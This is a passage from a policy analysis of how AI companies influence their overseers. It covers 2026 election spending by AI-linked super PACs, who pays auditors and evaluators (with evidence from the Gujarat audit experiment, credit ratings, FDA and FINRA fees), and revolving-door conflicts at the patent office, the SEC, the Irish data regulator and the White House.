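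Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts of the code, especially their demands on copyright and outside testing. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional. Outside evaluation survived in the final version, with exceptions. Meta then refused to sign, which suggests that it had not got what it wanted despite its privileged access. Human rights protections were the clearest loss, but the record does not show how much of this was due to the developers, and some experts also wanted the code to concentrate on a few catastrophic risks.

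Technical standards are less visible to the public and may matter more, because a company that follows an official standard is generally presumed to comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Civil society representatives often lack the time and money for years of technical meetings.

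One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the committee down. The standards did miss their 2025 deadline. Companies that wanted the act's duties postponed would benefit from a delay, but engineers could also have missed the deadline because they found it hard to turn a broad law into precise tests. The committee's drafts, with a record of who proposed each change, might show which explanation is right, but its attendance lists cannot.

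### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' investors and executives spent far more on the American midterm elections of November 2026 than the companies spent on federal lobbying. They spent the money mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors.

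Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be used in elections. The condition restricts Anthropic's own dollars, but a donation that pays for a group's research or advertising can free other money for campaigns. Anthropic's employees can also each give up to $5,000 a year to a separate company committee formed in April (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

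Public First, which supports AI regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, was wrong when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported, 10 won, according to NDTV Profit. They included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when the count appeared.

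The two groups spent more on the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan than on any other contest. Leading the Future had announced in November 2025 that Bores, one of the candidates, would be its first target. It spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future may thus have helped to keep a particular opponent out of Congress, but the winner did not share its position. The group also lost some support because of his defeat. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor and the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

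Published totals for the elections differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $117 million or more | Sum of the two groups' totals in NDTV Profit | Public First's own figure and a minimum for Leading the Future |
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
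| $50.7 million | Sledge, from federal records | Primaries only |
| $21.3 million | Sledge, from federal records | The Bores primary only |

The largest total probably includes money spent outside House and Senate races. For instance, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, which a count of congressional races would omit. Public First's figure may also include general advertising and costs that federal records don't assign to a candidate. The two groups' figures for the Bores race add up to about $23 million, slightly more than Sledge's number. Rounding or late filings could explain the difference.

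By any of these counts, the groups spent less than some other political spenders. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, compared with 59% for Public First's. The difference mostly reflects whom the groups chose to support. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without the group's spending, and the other eight had an even chance, an average of 42 would have won without it. The 41 wins are therefore compatible with the spending having had no effect.

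Its results in contested races were poor. The super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites a tally showing that most Republicans backed by either AI group lost in the closest races. Public First took more risks in choosing candidates, which lowers its win rate but means its money could have made more of a difference. Nobody has compared its candidates with similar ones who got no help.

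A winner may also ignore the donor's wishes. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future had helped in his run for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Money spent on safe candidates may still buy access to them once they are in office, and this would show up later in meetings and amendments.

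### How a threat could work without being carried out

Fairshake developed the strategy that the AI groups copied. It built a large fund, punished a few candidates who wanted strict rules for cryptocurrency, and helped friendly candidates in both parties. Other politicians could see this and decide to avoid the subject.

A legislator considering a strict AI bill might drop it if

p × d × S > B,

where p is the chance that the group will campaign against the legislator, d is how much that campaign would raise the chance of losing, S is the value of keeping the seat and B is the benefit of sponsoring the bill. With p at 10% and d at 20 percentage points, sponsoring the bill costs 2% of the value of the seat. A legislator who cares mostly about housing or health care may not think an AI bill is worth that.

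Leading the Future started with about $100 million, enough to pay for about 12 campaigns like the one it ran against Bores. But hundreds of legislators could have worried about being among the 12 targets. If the threat had worked perfectly, the group would not have needed to spend anything. Neither low spending nor a high win rate is therefore a reliable measure of a group's strength.

Researchers could test whether the threat worked by comparing legislators who plan to run again with those who are retiring and have no seat to lose, though no one has done so yet. If the threat worked, only the first group would have become less willing to sponsor strict AI bills after June 2026.

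There are reasons to think the threat weakened during the year. Public First's defence of Bores showed other candidates that they might get help, which would reduce d. Voters also turned against the industry, and two-thirds of respondents to an exit poll said that AI would do more harm than good to society. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending on the midterms up to late October, including primaries, went to contested general-election races, which Sledge interprets as a sign that the groups had noticed the public mood. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear going against voters more than they feared the industry's money.

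Blocking a federal law takes less influence than passing one. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. This helps Leading the Future stop a strict federal law but hinders its plan to override state laws, because that would also require an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. Until Congress passes such a ban, the companies have to fight strict bills in each state.

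## Whether an overseer paid by the companies judges them fairly

Critics of industry funding often treat several arrangements as one. A developer may hire and pay its own assessor, as companies do with accounting firms. It may have to pay a levy to a body it did not choose and cannot leave, as American brokers pay FINRA. Or taxpayers may pay, as they do for the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models.

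A developer that hires its own assessor can replace it after one bad report. A company that pays a levy cannot do this alone, although the industry can lobby to lower the levy or abolish the body. If taxpayers fund the assessor, companies that want to weaken it have to persuade the legislature to cut its budget. Companies keep some influence under all three arrangements, but influence is harder to gain when they can't choose their assessor, and they often need their rivals' help.

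Many AI plans combine these arrangements. Industry would fund Google's regulatory organization, but each developer would at first hire its own auditor. Jayapal's charter authority would be a government body that collects compulsory fees. Industry funding is little evidence of how strict either plan's assessors would be, because that also depends on who chooses them.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

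A hypothetical auditor expects to earn $25 million in future fees from one developer. If it honestly reports that the developer's new model is unsafe, it has a 50% chance of losing those fees, an expected loss of $12.5 million. As with Freedman's competing verifiers, the auditor has a financial reason to report honestly only if the expected penalty for a false report exceeds that loss. If one false report in ten is discovered, the penalty must exceed $125 million.

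Few auditors of AI could pay that much. To deter an auditor with assets of only $40 million, the government would have to detect almost a third of false reports. Damage to the auditor's reputation would add to the penalty, but a reputation for leniency might attract developers.

The figures change if a public body assigns the auditor and pays it a fixed fee. The developer can no longer dismiss the auditor, though it might complain to the public body and ask for a different one next time. The table uses an assumed success rate of 2% for these complaints.

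| Who chooses the auditor | Chance of losing the fees after an adverse report | Average cost of honesty | Penalty needed if 10% of false reports come to light | Penalty needed if 20% come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 50% | $12.5 million | $125 million | $62.5 million |
| A public body that hears complaints | 2% | $500,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| A public body that ignores complaints | 0% | Nothing | Any penalty | Any penalty |

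Paying auditors from a central fund would achieve little if developers could still choose them, because strict auditors would lose the work. Assigning auditors to developers would not prevent bribery, but a bribe is a crime that leaves evidence, whereas a developer that hires its own auditor can legally reward leniency by renewing the contract.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assigned auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed the scheme for a random selection of about half of 473 plants.

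The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

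The remaining plants still hired their own auditors, who often reported false results. For particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. Rechecks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

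Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. These plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.

Gujarat already had rules that should have prevented this. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. AI developers' auditors might face similar rules, but these would not be enough if developers still chose the auditors and nobody checked their work.

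Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

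Even so, the new arrangement did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of the plants just below the particulate limit, while the rechecks placed 14% there. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of assignment, central payment and rechecks because they introduced all three together. Reported pollution rose sharply when they started paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they had not randomised its timing.

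Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder in AI. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but the result of an AI test can depend on the tools and time that testers give the model. An AI scheme would have to standardise the test conditions before it could penalise auditors whose results differ from a recheck. Random assignment also works better with many auditors. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine an unreleased frontier model.

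The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of them. An honest report on a dangerous AI model would achieve less if no authority could delay the model's release.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between these dates to test whether charging issuers had made ratings more generous.

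They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why S&P's caught up.

The average increase in S&P's ratings was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is what one would expect if the fees had biased S&P's judgement.

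*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable explanation. A company that pays an agency may also give it confidential information, which leaves the agency with less reason to be cautious. After agencies switched to charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. The companies they rated more optimistically also later earned higher profits.

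If the agencies had raised their ratings only to please customers, their predictions should have become worse. But an agency with better information might have become more accurate at telling safe bonds from risky ones while still giving its most valuable customers slightly higher ratings than they deserved.

Charging investors does not guarantee better ratings. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge issuers. Of those three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investors also have interests of their own. Those who own a bond, for example, lose money if an agency downgrades it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that such interests can bias investor-paid ratings, though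 less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

The argument about confidential information matters for AI because a developer may show more to an evaluator it hired than to one a government imposed. A public body without a legal right to see unreleased models and internal records might be more independent but know less.

Bias could also do more damage in AI than in credit ratings. An error of a fifth of a category is small on a scale with many grades, but a similar error could turn a narrow fail into a pass when a test decides whether a developer may release a model. Rating agencies have many customers, so losing one would hurt them less than it would hurt an AI evaluator with four or five. Researchers can also discover which ratings were wrong because enough companies default, whereas a lenient AI evaluator might go unnoticed until a serious accident.

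### Compulsory fees for drug reviews and brokers

Since the early 1990s, American drug companies have had to pay a fee when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new medicine. They owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and cannot take their application to a more lenient agency. But in return for the fees, the FDA agreed to review most standard applications within a year and most urgent ones within six months. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal.

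The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, examined these deadlines with two colleagues in 2008. They reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market, than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed some of the data. The deadlines also let patients get effective medicines sooner.

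If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the fees gave reviewers no reason to favour a particular company but still affected safety, because the industry had obtained deadlines in return for its money and these put reviewers under pressure. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines might make the same mistakes, and an agency that charged fees without promising a quick decision might avoid them.

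This risk applies to Hassabis's plan, which would give the standards body up to 30 days to test a model. Its testers might discover a worrying behaviour on day 28 and have too little time to investigate it. The law could let them extend the period if they published a reason, and could forbid the body from negotiating its deadlines with the companies that fund it.

FINRA also relies on compulsory fees. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that member firms paid $958.8 million of FINRA's $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024, or about 59%. It argues that an AI body with similar funding could obstruct the industry only as much as the industry would tolerate.

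For *The Untouchables of Self-Regulation*, the law professor Andrew Tuch examined every FINRA disciplinary case from January 2008 to June 2013 to see how FINRA treated investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on selling shares and bonds. He concluded that it had punished remarkably few of them. According to Tech Trenches, he counted 18, none of whom had been punished for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of securities.

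Eighteen is a small number for more than five years that included a financial crisis, but FINRA's cases cannot show how many bankers broke the rules without being punished. FINRA may have left some misconduct to the SEC or to the bankers' clients, which are often large companies that can sue. A researcher could test for leniency more directly by checking how often FINRA had acted on misconduct that came to light in lawsuits or SEC cases.

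Industry funding also cannot fully explain the low number. Tuch notes that other scholars have praised FINRA's enforcement in general, and FINRA collects fees from both the firms that employ investment bankers and those that employ ordinary brokers. An industry-funded AI body could likewise be strict about small violations but lenient about the decisions that matter most to its largest members, and its total number of penalties would not show this.

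### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It pays for the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot punish the board for a decision by taking money back from the trust. But the trust will eventually run out, and Meta can refuse to refill it.

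Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, describe its record in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. The board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta on whether to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos urge AI companies to set up similar bodies with irrevocable funding and a duty to publish their reasons.

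The board has often overruled Meta, so the company's funding has not made it approve whatever Meta does. But its binding decisions, such as ordering Meta to restore a deleted post, cost the company very little, whereas delaying a frontier model by a month could cost its developer a great deal. The board's record is therefore not evidence of how it would behave if a decision threatened a large part of the company's income.

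The adoption rate is also hard to interpret because it includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part, and some that it might have followed without the board's advice. The board can recommend changes to Meta's general policies but cannot require them. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful speech. A few months later, the board criticised the company for making the changes hastily. Its secure funding left it free to criticise Meta, but it could not stop the changes.

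### Who pays today's AI evaluators

Organisations that assess AI generally rely on both philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). These organisations are small. In January 2026, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models mainly for deception, had about 15 to 20. By contrast, the British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year.

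METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Donors have paid for much of its work. Apollo Research received early funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Evaluators have good reason to disclose such a link, particularly when they examine Anthropic or a competitor, although the link is not evidence that any donor influenced a result.

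An evaluator that accepts no fees still depends on developers for access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have considerable control over the terms of that access, so an evaluator may soften its conclusions to be allowed to test the next model. It may also need access to persuade donors that its work matters. Philanthropic funding would not remove the pressure to soften conclusions, but a legal right of access could.

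Brundage and colleagues propose rules to protect auditors' independence:

- An auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, and no single client should provide so much of its revenue that losing the client would threaten its independence.
- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they examine, and everyone else on the team should disclose any shares they hold.
- Auditors should keep their assessments separate from consulting work, and the public should be able to see their financial ties in a register.
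- Standard contracts should prevent developers from shopping for an auditor with easier terms.

Some of the people who wrote the proposal work at METR and Apollo Research, so they helped write rules that could apply to their own employers. The rules would still restrict these organisations' income and expose their financial ties.

The limit on revenue would be hard to meet. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there may not be seven that want its services. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, which would make the rule workable but give each client more influence. An evaluator could also work for smaller AI companies, although this would take scarce experts away from frontier models.

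These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but not end it, because a developer could still choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to see progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct financial dependence on developers. They list insurers, business customers, industry-wide levies and funds run by regulators as possible sources of money, but recommend none because the evidence is still limited.

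Insurers have a reason to estimate risk accurately, since they lose money if they set prices too low. But this applies only to losses they cover. If a policy pays up to $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for research to tell the two apart. Public money would have to cover the most extreme risks.

### Compute levies, neutral standards and pooled funds

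Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Anyone running AI on American infrastructure would contribute, including users of foreign and open-weight models. Each developer would provide a smaller share of the overseer's income than if only a few developers paid, and so would have less influence over the overseer. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate to prevent the overseer from having too little money or an ever-growing budget.

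Even a small levy could pay for many audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. If customers spent $200 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough for up to 200 such audits. The levy could also cover the most demanding kind of audit, which involves continuous access to a company's systems and could cost several million dollars a year per company.

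The levy would spread the cost less widely than it appears to, because a few companies provide much of the computing power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest providers, and each has invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also develops frontier models itself. The law would have to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, or developers with their own data centres would pay nothing. Even with a levy, developers would keep some control over the overseer under Thomas's plan, because they would still elect some of its board.

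The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would keep industry money out of safety standards and have institutions with a record of public-interest work run the tests. Each company would commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. The agreement would also cover models the company used only internally.

An evaluator with a secure budget can still lose access to the next model. Thomas's levy leaves that problem open, and linking money to access would address it. But developers would have to sign the agreement, and would regain their leverage when it came up for renewal. The proposal also does not identify a source for the neutral money that would pay for standards. Tech Trenches would rely on public money for the whole body. If several governments or foundations shared the cost of the standards, no single one could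 stop the work by withdrawing.

A pooled fund with assigned auditors would do most to reduce what auditors stand to lose by reporting honestly. It is also the only one of these remedies supported by experimental evidence, though that evidence is for a package of changes that included it. A public body could choose at random from the auditors qualified to examine a particular model, after excluding any with financial ties to its developer. It could also pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. If only three auditors were qualified, however, a developer would soon know all of them, and conflicts of interest might leave no choice. The fund might therefore have to train new auditors before assignment could work well.

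These remedies could also work together. A levy on computing power could pay for the audits, public money could pay for the standards, and a public body could assign the auditors. A developer would then have no contract to cancel or individual payment to withhold, but it could still offer the auditor's staff well-paid jobs.

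## Whether overseers favour past or future employers

The prospect of a job can bias even an overseer who takes no money from the developers. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or hope to join them. A government that excluded everyone with such ties would have few people left who could examine a model. If it hires people with these ties, the public has to trust them to judge a past or future employer fairly.

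Shares can create a stronger conflict of interest than an old job. Suppose an engineer leaves a developer for a government laboratory job that pays $250,000 a year, but keeps $5 million of the developer's shares. A decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the engineer $500,000, or two years' pay.

### Two opposed predictions

Economists disagree about how the hope of a future job influences officials. Officials may go easy on the firms they want to join, or they may enforce the rules strictly because firms like to hire people who have proved their skill. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call the lenient behaviour "rent seeking" and attribute the strict behaviour to "human capital", the expertise that makes an official worth hiring.

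Whether overseers favour future employers depends largely on why those firms hire them. A firm that wants a former official's contacts will value someone who stayed friendly with it, while one that wants expertise will value someone who noticed what others missed. AI developers might hire testers for either reason. A tester who showed that a model could help plan a cyberattack would have skills that a developer's own security team needs, but one who kept quiet about it would have done the developer a favour.

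### Patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The firms, which file applications for inventors, pay better than the office does. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000.

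Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. They could not have produced this result by choosing easy applications from a favoured firm, because the patent office assigns applications almost at random within each group of specialists. The difference remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions across firms and adjusted for each firm's usual success rate.

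Other results make it less likely that examiners approved a firm's applications and later took a job there because they admired its work. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their later employer, where they might also have applied. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old university, where they often found work, but examiners who stayed at the office did not.

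The additional patents were probably weaker, since patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. None of this shows that an examiner and a firm struck a deal, since, as Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, an unspoken understanding would leave the same pattern.

### Lawyers at the SEC

deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite at the SEC. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Since 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, the researchers did not use victories to measure how strict a lawyer had been. They looked instead at the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer had charged the company's chief executive personally.

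In cases that included damages, SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had obtained more than their colleagues. Their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm at the median for this specialism, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

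The study also contains some signs of leniency. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their next firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both cases, the firm may have valued their contacts more than their skill in court. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms did not differ consistently from their colleagues, which is mildly reassuring about favouritism towards past employers.

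The main gap is that deHaan and colleagues could study only cases the SEC had filed, so they would miss a lawyer who did a firm a favour by recommending no charges. In *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, POGO objected that statistics may not capture the revolving door's subtler effects. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC enforcement staff "inconclusive".

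### Which AI officials face the greater temptation

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) reviews the research and concludes that the revolving door's effects differ between agencies. Comparing the SEC with the patent office suggests why. An SEC lawyer argues against an experienced opponent whose law firm can see how good the lawyer is, and the lawyer's next employer is not the company accused of fraud. A patent examiner, however, decides on applications filed by the examiner's next employer, and supervisors busy with their own cases rarely overturn those decisions.

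An AI official's position resembles a patent examiner's. The developer being examined may be the official's next employer, and much of the evidence is confidential, so few people could notice a favour. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so offending one closes off a large part of the job market.

Testers who look for flaws resemble the SEC lawyers, because developers pay for that skill. The temptation to be lenient is probably greater for the official who decides whether a flaw should delay a release, since developers don't need to hire people for their willingness to delay products. An agency could give the two jobs to different people and publish its reasons for each release decision, so that other experts could question lenient ones.

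Skilled overseers can also show favouritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies of credit-rating analysts who later joined companies they had rated. The analysts had rated those companies slightly higher, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in one study. In the other study, they were also more accurate overall than their colleagues. An agency that judged its AI testers only by their overall accuracy could therefore miss a bias towards one developer.

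### How KPMG obtained inspection secrets

Staff who move to industry can take secrets with them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's audits. Its inspectors had found many deficiencies at KPMG, one of the largest firms. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), senior people at KPMG then obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. They had staff revise the papers for some of those audits after KPMG had issued its reports on them.

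Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019) adds that the stolen data came from PCAOB staff who wanted jobs at KPMG. Some of the people involved had already moved from the board to KPMG. KPMG paid $50 million and admitted the facts.

The case shows how a developer could defeat an AI test without influencing the tester's judgement, though not how often such cases occur. Hassabis's standards body would rely on secret tests, but a departing tester would know the questions. The body could replace its tests whenever someone who had seen them left for a developer, but good tests take time and money to write. It could also limit how many tests each employee sees, as long as enough people could still check one another's work.

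### A former Meta lobbyist at the Irish regulator

In September 2025, the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as one of three heads of the Data Protection Commission. The commission enforces EU privacy law against many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland. Sweeney had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp from 2015 to 2021, and then for the payments company Stripe.

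The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the appointment process was unfair. It argued that EU law requires a data protection authority to be "above any suspicion of partiality", according to The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist’s appointment to Irish data commission ‘conflict of interest’*. The Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reported that a rival candidate had also complained, because the interview panel included a lawyer who had worked for large technology companies.

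The Department of Justice answered it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment (Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). A European Commission spokesman told RTÉ that the Commission had no power to act on the appointment. A former colleague argued in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset* that Sweeney's experience could help the regulator.

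Sweeney gave her own answer at a conference in 2026, as Bracy (2026) reported in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*. She said she and the other two commissioners had agreed on her first day that she would take no part in decisions on Meta or Stripe matters from her years at each company. She also wanted more people with industry backgrounds to join regulators.

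Her recusal deals with the most obvious problem, that she would be judging work she took part in. But as she described it, the recusal would not cover a Meta product launched in 2024, such as an AI system trained on users' posts. It also cannot remove a shared outlook, if she has one. The other commissioners can outvote her, so her appointment is less risky than it would have been when one person ran the commission. The complaint about the interview panel is harder to answer, because a recusal after the appointment cannot correct a biased selection.

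### David Sacks's investments

Sacks advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping large investments in technology. He held a temporary post that limited him to working 130 days a year, and he resigned in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking him whether he had exceeded the limit.

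*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It noted that his filings described 438 of the technology investments as software or hardware companies. A reader who relied on those labels could easily miss a link to AI.

Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The White House can waive this rule if it considers the interest "not so substantial" that it would affect the official's work, as it did for Sacks. His waiver for cryptocurrency covered "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in that industry (The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*). Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics, called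 his documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

Sacks replied that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. He had given up holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported a White House statement that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of which was his own.

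Sacks may have made a real sacrifice and still had a serious conflict of interest. For a hypothetical official worth $2 billion, $50 million in AI shares is only 2.5% of their wealth, but a 20% rise in the share price would earn them $10 million. Outsiders also had trouble checking the size of Sacks's interests. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren complained that his disclosure form was not public.

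It is much harder to show that the investments changed his advice. Sacks helped shape the December 2025 order against state AI laws, which OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had sought for months, but he might have supported it even if he had owned no shares. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that he worried more about Sacks's judgement than about his conflicts of interest. Bannon would presumably have objected just as much to an adviser with the same opinions and no investments.

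Sacks still advises the president as co-chair of a science and technology council. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of the three directors of a political group that campaigns for lighter AI rules are senior executives at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. A disclosure form that covered only Sacks' own holdings would not reveal this link, though the link does not show that he runs the group.

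### The Super Intelligence Force

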